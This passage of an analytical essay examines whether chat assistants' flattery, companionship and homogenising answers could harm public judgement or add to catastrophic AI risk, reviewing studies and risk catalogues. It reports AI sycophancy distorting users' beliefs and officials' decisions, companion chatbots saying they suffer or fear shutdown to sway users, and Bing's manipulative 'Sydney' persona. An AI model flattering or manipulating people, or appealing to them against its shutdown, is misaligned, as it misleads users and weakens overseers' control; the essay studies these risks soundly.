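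Using a different assistant from everyone else may not prevent this, because different models often give similar answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests that people had actually made. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two answers with nearly the same meaning have a similarity close to 1. For a single model, the average similarity between answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba produced the same motto for a self-help page, beginning "Empower Your Journey".

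These figures make the answers seem more alike than they are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to one request will share a topic, a format and many words. Even pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues reported between models. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some real repetition remains after accounting for shared topic, format and wording.

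Jiang and colleagues' best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time. They said the answers formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues read 2,150 of the original answers, from 43 models, with the help of a language model and found rivers in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. This correction makes the models look more uniform on this request than Jiang and colleagues claimed. But answers about time were among the least varied across the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and changing the prompt alone made answers more varied.

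Neither team collected answers from people. Many people would also compare time to a river, and without knowing how many, we can't tell whether the models' answers are less varied than their users' answers. The experiments on essays and stories are better evidence because they compared people who had help with people who didn't.

### Beliefs

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. These participants were twice as likely as people writing alone to produce a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), and their answers to a later survey moved in the same direction. Most hadn't noticed the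 assistant's bias.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues confirmed the result in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Participants' attitudes "converged toward the AI's position", according to the abstract reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. The second experiment covered the death penalty, fracking, genetically modified crops and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. The researchers had measured its 1,097 participants' opinions weeks earlier, and the control group's opinions didn't shift, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Warning people about the bias did not prevent the effect.

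The researchers had deliberately slanted these assistants, so the experiments show that a shared slant can move people's opinions, but not that the assistants on sale have one. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes an experiment with ordinary assistants, in which more than 4,000 Americans discussed policies with one of six leading models while a control group discussed travel. The models tended to move opinion in the same direction as deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss an issue at length. That direction is reassuring, but the result concerns average opinion, which can move while people remain as divided as before.

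To find out whether opinions have converged, researchers would have to follow a large group for years and compare people who use assistants with similar people who don't. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a proposal for such a study, claims that no adequate long-running field experiment has yet tested whether assistants moderate opinions or reflect them back. Companies' chat logs aren't enough on their own because, as *Long-term Measurements* (2026) explains, they show how people really use chatbots but aren't designed to show what caused a change.

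### Together or apart?

Flattery should push people's opinions apart, because the assistant agrees with everyone and people start with different views. But giving many people the same answers should make their opinions more alike. A small model shows how both can be true.

Suppose we measure each person's opinion x as its distance from the answer the assistant would give to someone it knew nothing about. After a conversation, the person moves a share w of the way towards whatever the assistant told them. If the assistant gives everyone that same answer, each distance shrinks to (1 − w)x. Variance, the usual measure of how spread out opinions are, depends on squared distances, so it falls to (1 − w)² of its original value. With w = 0.2, 64% of the variance is left.

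An assistant that adjusts its answer to the user's opinion gives different answers to people with different opinions. Let the user's opinion be x and the assistant's answer be kx, where k is 0 for an assistant that ignores the user's opinion and 1 for one that repeats it exactly. If the user gives that answer weight w, their new opinion is (1 − w)x + wkx, and the variance of opinions across users is multiplied by (1 − w + wk)².

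| What the assistant gives back | k | Variance left when w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer to everyone | 0 | 64% |
| An answer halfway towards the user's view | 0.5 | 81% |
| The user's own view | 1 | 100% |
| The user's view made 50% stronger | 1.5 | 121% |

Opinions spread out only if k is greater than 1, meaning the assistant exaggerates users' views. An assistant that moves only part of the way towards each user's view still draws users' opinions together, though more slowly than one that doesn't move at all. It can therefore flatter a user and make their opinions more like other people's in the same conversation.

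The experiments fit this picture fairly well. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an ordinary assistant made participants less polarized, and making the assistant more sycophantic pushed them back towards polarization. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, a strongly flattering chatbot made people's political attitudes more extreme, as the model predicts when k is above 1. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026), chatbots argued against the strongest political views of 1,035 people, who became less polarized on those issues.

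A chatbot that only asks questions can make opinions very slightly less alike. According to Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions*, people who had to justify their answers to an AI interviewer became more polarized on immigration and tariffs by less than a tenth of a point, presumably because they were persuading themselves.

The model describes a single conversation. If w stayed at 0.2 and everyone heard the same answer ten times, about 1% of the variance would remain. That result isn't credible, because the effects of single conversations mostly fade, and people's opinions are kept apart by their continuing differences in jobs, neighbours and bad experiences with landlords. The model is one step of the DeGroot model, which *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) describes as each person repeatedly adopting a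 weighted average of other people's opinions. Here everyone gives weight to the same outside source and none to friends or relatives.

### Familiar fights and unfamiliar questions

Which effect dominates probably depends on the question. Someone choosing between two kinds of pension often has no opinion for the assistant to flatter, so k is close to 0. They also have little reason to resist the answer, so w may be large. In an experiment reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy and then saw an AI's answer. They changed their own answer in about 33% of the trials in which the AI disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. This shows how readily people give way on a question that means little to them, though the 33% is not a direct measure of w.

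Someone who asks about abortion or immigration is more likely to reveal a firm view. *AI Pandering* describes conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety in which language models played users with various political views. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, and did so most for users with extreme views. Because the users were simulated, the study can measure k but not w. A chatbot can also move towards a user's view when k is below 1. In some conversations, the chatbot went further and encouraged political action.

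On contested questions, people may also ignore answers too far from their own views. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) summarizes older mathematical work showing that simple rules of influence can lead to agreement, separate clusters or fragmentation, depending on how much disagreement people tolerate. If a committed socialist and a committed libertarian each listen only to answers close to their own views, a shared assistant may move neither of them while drawing undecided people towards the middle.

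Journalists have disagreed about which way chatbots push opinion overall. In March 2026 John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* used tens of thousands of survey responses to examine the most popular chatbots. He concluded that all of them nudge people away from extreme positions, according to beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He seems to have tested the chatbots' replies, not what people believed afterwards. UnHerd (2026) called his analysis "questionable" and noted that he had classed ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as centre-left and Grok as centre-right. If people chose their assistant by its politics, opinions could converge within each camp but stay apart between camps, much as Barnes feared.

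The most likely outcome on present evidence is that chat assistants will leave long-running disputes about as bitter as they were, but make people's opinions more alike on the thousands of smaller questions that nobody argues about. Nobody has tested this prediction directly, and the pattern would be hard to notice because surveys mostly cover the long-running disputes.

### Why variety is worth keeping

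Agreement isn't bad in itself. If everyone who thinks the moon landing was faked changed their minds, opinions would be more alike and nobody would be worse off. Variety of opinion is valuable mainly because people make different mistakes and can correct each other's.

Suppose three doctors each diagnose an illness correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right about 78% of the time. If all three instead copy the same source, and that source is right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 70% of the time. The doctors agree more often than before, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

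The comparison changes if the assistant is more accurate than the individual doctors. An assistant that was right 85% of the time would beat the majority vote of three independent doctors, so they would do better to copy it. But the standard rises with the number of doctors. Eleven would reach about 92%, so an assistant would need to do better than that to replace their combined judgement. Real doctors also share some errors, partly because they went to the same medical schools, so the benefit of independence is smaller than these figures suggest.

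Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied a related problem in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region that grows only one crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that employers who all use the same tool to rank applicants can make worse hires overall, even if the tool is more accurate than any one employer's own judgement. Once the first employer has hired the top-ranked applicant, the second has to choose from the rest of the same list, including its mistakes. If the second employer had used its own judgement, it might have spotted a good applicant whom the tool had ranked too low.

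How much this matters in practice is disputed. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare". It leaves open how harmful monoculture is in other mathematical models. Hiring is also only an analogy for opinion, since voters don't compete for beliefs the way employers compete for applicants.

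### Could beliefs become locked in?

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, worry that chat assistants may learn from people who have already copied the assistants' views, rather than from people who know better and could correct them. Models learn from what people write and prefer, people learn from the models, and the next models learn from those people. Lock-in happens if this loop makes some set of beliefs so dominant that the alternatives disappear and new evidence can no longer bring them back.

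In their mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity with the help of one assistant:

1. Each person makes a slightly inaccurate observation of the quantity.
2. The assistant learns what everyone currently believes, combines it and reports the result.
3. Each person adds the report to their own evidence as though it were independent, although it already includes their own opinion.
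4. The assistant learns these more confident beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

Everyone therefore counts the same evidence repeatedly. The effect depends on trust. Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the assistant's trust in each of them, and λ₂ each person's trust in the assistant. A trust of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value, and 0.1 means discounting it tenfold. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group is certain to become convinced of a false value. With 100 people, this happens if both kinds of trust exceed 0.1.

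Lock-in looks almost unavoidable with a billion users only if λ₁ stays the same as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues note that people usually give each individual less weight in a larger group. If the assistant gave all its users together the weight of one fully trusted person, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and lock-in would require λ₂ to exceed 1, meaning that users trust the assistant more than themselves. Some people probably do on questions of tax law, but far fewer do on questions about their own street. The proof also doesn't establish how wrong the group will be, since a final belief very close to the truth can still count as false.

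Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 artificial people, all played by a small OpenAI model, who consulted a central authority about four controversial topics from Reddit. Their opinions converged and in every case ended up near one extreme. Measuring variance alone would miss the shift to an extreme. But because one model played all the people, they were already fairly similar at the start.

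The real-world test used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT's models through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. On their main measure, the trend also turned downwards each of the three times a new model version replaced an old one. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

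These results are suggestive at best. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and aren't sure why variety fell when it did. The messages also show more about what people wanted help with than about what they believed. A user who stops asking about euthanasia may have started using the site to debug code instead, without changing her mind about euthanasia.

### Schools, television and search engines

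Other institutions made people more alike long before chat assistants did. A national curriculum teaches millions of children the same account of a war, and most people who use a search engine read the first few results. Burn-Murdoch, quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), groups chatbots with radio and television, which experts and elites dominated because they were so expensive to run. Sourati and colleagues think global communication technologies were already reducing the variety of language and thought before language models arrived.

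These precedents are a good reason not to panic, since people in societies with two or three television channels still argued about nearly everything. But they don't show that the effect is harmless. A television news programme covers perhaps a dozen subjects a night and leaves viewers to make their own personal decisions, whereas a chat assistant will answer questions about almost anything, including whether to forgive a sister. People used to get different advice on such questions because they asked different friends.

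An assistant can also expose a person to more views. Someone in a village where everyone votes the same way can ask for the best case for the other party and get a fuller answer than most neighbours could give. In Hruschka and Appel's experiments, hearing the other side made people less polarized. However, if assistants give everyone the same case, each person may know more arguments than before while the country as a whole has fewer.

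## Could these harms add up to a catastrophe?

Chat assistants probably won't cause a catastrophe just by flattering people, keeping them company and making their opinions more alike. They could make another catastrophe more likely if they left people worse at noticing danger or less willing to act on it. Nobody has measured such an effect, so the case for it rests on a chain of argument.

### Four premises

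The argument needs four things to be true:

1. The effects found in experiments also occur in ordinary life, and they last.
2. They reach a large share of people, including those who make important decisions.
3. They build up faster than people correct them.
4. The total crosses a threshold for catastrophe, or makes another catastrophe likelier.

The argument works only if all four premises hold. If each had a 50% chance of holding given that the earlier ones did, the chance of all four holding would be about 6%. Someone can therefore find each premise fairly plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

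The main objection to the first premise is that most of the effect of a political conversation fades within months. But Barnes wrote in *Risks from AI persuasion* that a persuader doesn't have to change someone's mind for good, as long as the person keeps trusting it and comes back before the effect wears off.

Suppose one conversation shifts an opinion by 10 points and 40% of any shift remains a month later, which is roughly what the British experiments found for GPT-4o. With one such conversation a month, a person's opinion would eventually be about 17 points from where it started just after each one. With one a week, the shift would eventually pass 50 points. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first and that they all shift the opinion in the same direction. The second assumption is unlikely to hold for politics in general, because an ordinary assistant has no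 position to promote. It is more plausible for flattery, because the user supplies the direction and tends to stick to it.

The second premise is easy to support for the public, since more than a billion people use ChatGPT every week. But only about one conversation in 1,300 in Anthropic's sample had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and a society can withstand many people being mistaken if they aren't in charge of anything important.

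There is much less evidence about politicians. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that they may increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. This is a forecast, and the paper doesn't count how many politicians already do this. Ministers also have civil servants and rivals to tell them when they are wrong, though those people would be less helpful if they had all asked the same assistant.

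Whether the effects build up depends on whether anything corrects them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that attempts to correct them can move the problem elsewhere. If the state protects people from harmful changes in culture by deciding which content is acceptable, it gains power over how they understand the world. If citizens instead get more power to restrain the state, whatever AI has done to their opinions has more influence on the state.

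Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include only the feedback that makes things worse. He expects people to notice what is happening and fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI when they went on strike in 2023. These are good examples of people resisting a threat to their work, but weaker evidence that people would resist flattery, because the textile workers knew the looms were harming them, whereas people tend to think a flattering chatbot is fair.

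The fourth premise is the hardest to support, though there is a precedent in China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958. Local officials reported hugely inflated harvests because their superiors wanted good news. The government took grain based on those reports, and well over ten million people starved. The false reports were only part of the cause, since officials who told the truth risked severe punishment and the government kept taking grain long after the first signs of famine. The reports were so deadly because they reached people with enormous power whom nobody could safely contradict.

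### Many small harms and a trigger

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts two ways AI could end civilisation. On the "decisive" hypothesis, an abrupt event wipes out humanity or damages it beyond recovery. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many less severe disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares the process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom she quotes, defines catastrophe as "a single decisive event", which excludes the accumulative kind.

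Kasirzadeh borrows her reasoning from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance starts in one part, spreads to others and grows as failures in one part overload others. Eventually a small further disturbance abruptly changes the whole system.

Her example is a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse and riots follow. People distrust one another too much to cooperate to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

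Manipulation by AI assistants is one of the background conditions, but it does most of its damage after the power goes out. The trigger is a cyberattack and much of the earlier weakness comes from unemployment, so the scenario would change little if the assistants had behaved perfectly. Most of the manipulation is also deliberate propaganda. Assistants serve as "social companions" in this world, but emotional dependence plays no clear part in its collapse. Flattery could plausibly have some of the same effects as propaganda, since people whose assistants had confirmed their suspicions for years would be harder to reassure in an emergency.

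One of the two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a crisis in one region can disrupt the rest. It did show that, but not that such damage is irreversible. Most economies recovered within a few years, and the same connections carried vaccines.

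The other objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. She agrees that the interactions are complex, but replies that a model that includes them can guide monitoring and computer simulations. This is a reasonable research plan, but the hypothesis is very hard to test until somebody carries it out. She doesn't say where the critical thresholds lie, so nobody can tell how close today's level of flattery or distrust is to causing a collapse.

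Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, uses the distinction to argue that a rival model of AI risk should include more ways for a threat to arise. That is a good reason to include gradual routes in the catalogues, but not to expect those routes to involve conversation. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws a gradual loss of control as a flowchart in which AI displaces people from their jobs until they can't afford to live.

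### A culture that doesn't need people

Kulveit and colleagues describe a catastrophe that needs no trigger, in which humanity permanently loses its influence over the systems it depends on. Their account of culture borrows from evolutionary theory. Ideas, habits and values compete to spread, some by helping the people who adopt them and others by exploiting people's weaknesses. Until now, the harm from these has been limited because ideas that ruined a community tended to disappear with it.

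AI could remove that limit if it wrote and shared most stories and arguments and made up much of their audience. An idea could then spread no matter how much it harmed people. It would also have more chances to spread, because AI could produce and test new versions much faster than people learn to recognise the dangerous ones.

Kulveit and colleagues give an example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile and occasionally manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data for later models. People could then get Sydney-like behaviour from other companies' models, including Llama 3.1, with a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, as Kulveit and colleagues say. Humans also did much of the spreading, because they found Sydney entertaining, so this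 isn't yet a case of culture that doesn't need people.

Companion chatbots fit the argument more closely. Most people can't get unlimited patience and affection from other humans, and chatbots can supply both. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect AI to take on many of the roles of colleagues, advisers, therapists and partners. They don't think this is obviously bad in itself, but they worry that people would have less say in how their culture changes, even while human art and writing flourished. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the states around them.

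*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes written in reply, doubts that culture would go this way. AI may supply most of it, but people will still choose what to consume as long as they have the money. People whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who are flourishing. The notes also argue that handing decisions to AI could be a great improvement if the AI were competent, truthful and committed to human interests. Their author guesses that total human disempowerment by AI that behaves as intended is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe from AI that does not behave as intended.

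The point about copying is good, but it holds only when people can see who is doing badly. If a man loses his job because he spends all day with a companion chatbot, his friends can take warning, but a man whose assistant has made him overconfident may look successful for years. If everyone's opinions drift in the same direction, nobody stands out as a warning or an example to follow.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to build the strongest version of the argument it criticises, and describes the result as more convincing than expected. Flattery is important in this version. Companies sell assistants that flatter people more and more subtly. The assistants are accurate about anything users can check but play down the long-term danger, and most people prefer them to truthful rivals. This fits the experiments in which people chose the flattering chatbot and considered it unbiased.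 But the scenario assumes that AI already does much of the economy's work. Flattery makes people slow to object to what that AI is doing, so an assistant of today's ability would not be enough.

### Ideologies that are harder to leave

Barnes also thought about how ideas compete, but in her version people hold the ideas and AI helps to pass them on. Political and religious ideologies spread when believers recruit others and pass their beliefs on to their children. Believers often fail at this because children drift away, converts pick up only part of the doctrine, and awkward facts put people off. Highly persuasive AI could help pass ideas on more faithfully, and an idea's success would then depend less on whether it was true.

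Small improvements in passing on a creed could add up over generations, as an invented example shows. If 70% of each generation keeps its parents' creed and nobody returns to it later, 17% of the family line still holds it after five generations. If an AI tutor raised the share who keep it to 95%, 77% would still hold it after five generations.

Barnes expected people to want such tools. Parents who feared that somebody else's AI would manipulate their children would have a reason to allow them only an AI that shared the family's views. She cites surveys from 2016 in which about 25% of British people and 40% of Americans said they would be unhappy if their child married someone from the opposite political party. The surveys show that many parents care about their children's politics. Teenagers have long disagreed with their parents anyway, and the surveys are not evidence that an AI tutor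 could prevent this.

Barnes feared that, in the extreme case, societies would split into isolated camps or authoritarian governments would become very hard to dislodge. Neither outcome has to kill anybody directly, but either could leave societies unable to discover their mistakes and cooperate, just when they have to manage technologies that could kill a great many people.

She also saw a weakness in her argument. People often profess strange beliefs to show which group they belong to, and don't act on them. Such beliefs may be easy for an AI to change, but changing them matters less. A pupil can also give the tutor the answers it is programmed to accept without believing them.

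The experiments give mixed support. AI has talked people out of conspiracy theories about as well as into new ones, so it could help someone leave a sect as easily as stay in it. Much depends on who controls the assistant and whether people can use a different one. Barnes expected a race between persuasive systems and truthful assistants. Truthful assistants could filter out the manipulation if they spread first, but otherwise the people in charge of the persuasive systems could take over any attempt to check whether those systems were truthful. Her argument is most convincing for a country whose government decides which assistants its citizens may use.

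### Unwilling to switch it off

In one of the futures Barnes imagined, companies fight off regulation through companion chatbots that tell users they fear modification or shutdown. She had already seen a small sign of this among users of the companion app Replika, some of whom advised others to close the app properly when they weren't using it because their own companion had said it suffered when left alone.

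In a comment on *Risks from AI persuasion*, a reader described a quick experiment that asked GPT-3 five times for its opinion on an invented bill to limit chatbots' power to persuade. It supported the bill twice, opposed it twice and gave a confused answer once. The reader thought companies wouldn't have to teach chatbots to argue on their own behalf, because chatbots would pick up the idea from public discussion and do it more often if users rewarded it. Five answers from an old model prove very little, but preference training produces flattery in much the same way.

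Jedlička imagines a political bloc of "AI-loyalists", made up of people whose jobs depend on the AI industry and people who have grown attached to AI systems. But he expects others to react the opposite way. An assistant that is always present and advising could provoke what psychologists call "reactance", the urge to resist something that seems to threaten one's freedom. A society might then argue bitterly about AI instead of drifting into dependence. That would make a quiet loss of control less likely, though he warns that the conflict could turn violent.

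The closest thing to a real test is OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o, which user protests delayed by about six months but didn't prevent. The protesters had no reason to think the model threatened the world, and many would presumably have felt differently if they had. But six months could be a long time to leave a dangerous system running.

Poor judgement could delay a shutdown even if nobody is attached to the AI. Suppose an official has to decide whether a 400-page incident report justifies switching off a system that hospitals and banks rely on. She tells an AI assistant that she suspects the incident was minor and asks it for a summary. A sycophantic assistant would tend to confirm her suspicion. This seems a more direct danger than public affection for chatbots, because only a few people usually make such decisions. No study has yet shown that this happens in decisions at that level.

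In both cases, the dangerous system has to exist first, so attachment and bad advice can only make the catastrophes in the catalogues harder to stop.

### Reasons for doubt

Many past warnings that a new medium would ruin public judgement now look exaggerated. In 1938 American newspapers reported mass panic over a radio play about a Martian invasion, but historians later found little sign of it. Barnes pointed out that the propaganda studies she had looked at usually found small effects, such as one or two percentage points of vote share, although most had tested small doses. People have also long been able to fake photographs without doing much harm.

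Jedlička mentions a less comforting precedent, the printing press. It allowed the ideas of the Reformation to spread widely and plausibly contributed to the Thirty Years' War, which killed millions of people. He regards the press as a catalyst that acted alongside existing political and economic tensions, which is about the most anyone could claim for chat assistants. He also warns against survivorship bias, because only societies that survived their media scares can look back on them.

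A sceptic can add that people have learned over a few decades to be more alert to spam, online radicalisation and addictive games. Kulveit and colleagues accept this and call the result "cultural antibodies", but they worry that AI will produce new dangers faster than people can adapt. People also need feedback to adapt. Someone who misses a train because of a wrong answer will check the timetable next time, but someone who falls out with his sister after flattering advice may never connect the quarrel with the advice.

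Companies can also change their products quickly. OpenAI began withdrawing its most flattering model three days after releasing it. This weakens the comparison with climate change, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, while a company can replace the model behind a billion people's conversations overnight. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that gradual dangers in general give people time to study the problem as it develops, with better AI to help them, so much of the work could reasonably wait.

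Waiting to fix a fault makes sense when users will complain about it. It is a worse plan if opinions are becoming more uniform, because researchers who start measuring in ten years won't know how varied opinions used to be. A quick fix also requires a company that wants to make it, and a company may not want to remove flattery that its users like. Open models are harder to fix because no one can recall them from people who have already downloaded them.

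Finally, a harm can be serious without being a catastrophe. Road accidents kill more than ten million people every decade, but hardly anyone considers them a threat to civilisation. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager to hide his feelings from his family needs fixing whether or not it weakens civilisation. Exaggerating such harms could backfire if people lost interest in them when the predicted collapse didn't come.

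Given the sceptical arguments, a collapse caused mainly by chat assistants seems very unlikely. Those arguments are less persuasive against the more modest claim that assistants could make other disasters worse. Even if average effects are small, the public slowly adapts and companies can change their products, a few officials could still be badly misled in a crisis.

### What the disjunctive argument gains

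Adding improbable routes to the disjunctive argument doesn't change its conclusion much. In the invented example, five independent routes at 5% each gave a total probability of 22.6%. Adding the four routes discussed here would raise the total only to 22.9% if they were independent too and each had a 0.1% chance.

These harms add even less to the total risk if they share causes with routes already on the list. The cultural route that Kulveit and colleagues describe requires AI that can replace people in nearly every role they play in culture. A world with such AI would also face most of the older dangers, so some of its catastrophes would already be counted. Attachment to a dangerous system adds nothing to the total, because every such case would also count as a failure to control that system.

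The result is different if these harms make other routes more likely. Suppose poorer public judgement raised the chance of each of the five original routes from 5% to 6%. The total chance of catastrophe would rise to 26.6%, slightly more than if there were a sixth independent route with a 5% chance. A harm that never causes a catastrophe by itself could therefore matter as much as one of the main entries in a catalogue.

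Such an effect might enter Barrett and Baum's fault tree through three of its six conditions: containment fails, people fail to give the AI safe goals, and nothing deters it from acting. Each depends partly on how well people judge a situation and respond to it. With the probability of every condition set at 80%, the chance of catastrophe was about 26%. Raising just those three to 85% increases it to about 31%.

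These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the size of the effect or even its direction. If assistants improved people's judgement overall and cut the risk on each of the five routes from 5% to 4.5%, the total would fall from 22.6% to 20.6%. An assistant helps to lower the risk when it corrects a false rumour about a vaccine, but helps to raise it when it confirms the rumour because the user already believes it.

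## Do today's risk lists and safety rules give these harms more weight?

Most of the main risk lists published since 2023 include manipulation and overreliance on AI, but they still have little on flattery or on people's opinions becoming more alike. Company safety rules have changed less consistently. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangers it tracks most closely, while Google DeepMind added it to its own list.

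Critics who call a harm "underweighted" can mean at least four things:

- risk lists give it less space than other harms;
- researchers and funders spend less time and money on it;
- weaker rules apply to it;
- people's estimate of the expected harm (its probability multiplied by its size) is lower than the evidence supports.

Only the last of these is necessarily a mistake. A short entry, a small budget or a weak rule is a problem only if the harm is large enough to deserve more.

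### Space in the lists

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) gave "Persuasive AIs" its own section, alongside bioterrorism. They noted that hundreds of thousands of people were already paying for chatbots sold as friends and lovers, and that whoever controlled such a chatbot could use it to spread personalised disinformation. They thought that in a world full of persuasive systems, people's beliefs might depend almost entirely on which AI they talked to most, a scenario much closer to Barnes's bots than to Bostrom's scheming machine.

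But the section belongs to a chapter on malicious use, so most of its examples involve someone who intends harm. A chatbot that flatters people because they like being flattered doesn't obviously fit. Companions also appear in the section on dangerous AI agents, where Hendrycks and colleagues predict that some people will grow attached to chatbots and demand autonomy for them. Like the older catalogues, this passage treats the attachment mainly as a step towards a machine out of control.

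Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023) does much better on harm that nobody intends. It sorts risks by accountability, asking whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together, and whether they meant it. Two of its six types are well-meant products whose effects turn out bigger or worse than their makers expected, and the invented stories that illustrate them come close to describing today's assistants:

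- An "indulging advice bot" helps people talk about stress, and does well in a six-month trial. More than half of people in their twenties come to use it. It often tells them to get some distance from whatever is stressing them, and because their friends hear the same advice, whole groups leave their jobs or colleges together.
- An email helper learns from which of its suggestions people send. They send more when it makes them nervous about the other person, so over several years it teaches a large part of the population to distrust one another.
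- A mediation tool learns to keep government negotiators coming back. It settles their short-term disputes while making treaties so complicated that governments can't manage without it. Trade declines and wars become more frequent.

The third story shows how influence over people could lead to deaths on a large scale, a step that Sotala's table left out. It's only a story, and it depends on governments failing to notice for years that a tool is making their treaties worse. But Critch and Russell also conclude from such cases that a system should behave more cautiously the more copies of it are running. For example, a million copies of a bot would fill a park if they all sent people there for lunch, even though the same advice from a single copy would be harmless.

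MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* divides the largest collection, a database of more than 1,700 risks from 74 published lists, into 24 groups. One group, "overreliance and unsafe use", includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties. Another, loss of human agency, covers people who hand over important decisions and may become less able to think for themselves. Uniformity appears only in a group about the declining value of human work, and concerns culture more than opinion. None of the 24 definitions mentions flattery. The closest one covers AI-generated misinformation that matches what people already believe.

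The first version of the database, from August 2024, drew on 43 documents. *Global AI Adoption is Outpacing Risk Understanding Warns MIT CSAIL* reports that about 41% of them covered the broader category that contains overreliance and loss of agency, while 76% covered failures and limitations of AI systems. The gap may have changed since, because MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) records 31 more lists, including one devoted to public chatbots. The percentages also count a document whether it gives a category one sentence or a chapter, so Turchin and Denkenberger's four sentences on the superaddictive drug would count as coverage.

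*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is governments' main shared reference. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to its advisory panel. According to a summary by Inside Privacy, the report puts manipulation under malicious use. It also has a category for "systemic" risks, meaning broad social harms from widespread use, which includes AI's effects on human autonomy and, in that context, companion chatbots. This category suits mass daily conversation well, since it covers harms that can arise even when nobody misuses the system and it doesn't malfunction.

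### What experts expect

The fourth meaning of "underweighted" requires estimates of harm. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected some for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts to rate the MIT database's 24 groups of risk over three rounds. The experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers between rounds.

Overreliance ranked 20th of the 24 risks for severity, but the experts still gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if companies and governments take sensible, affordable precautions. They didn't rate persuasion separately. It belongs to a group called "dangerous capabilities", which also includes designing weapons and hacking. The experts gave the whole group a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody takes extra precautions, so we can't tell from that figure how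 much persuasion itself worries them.

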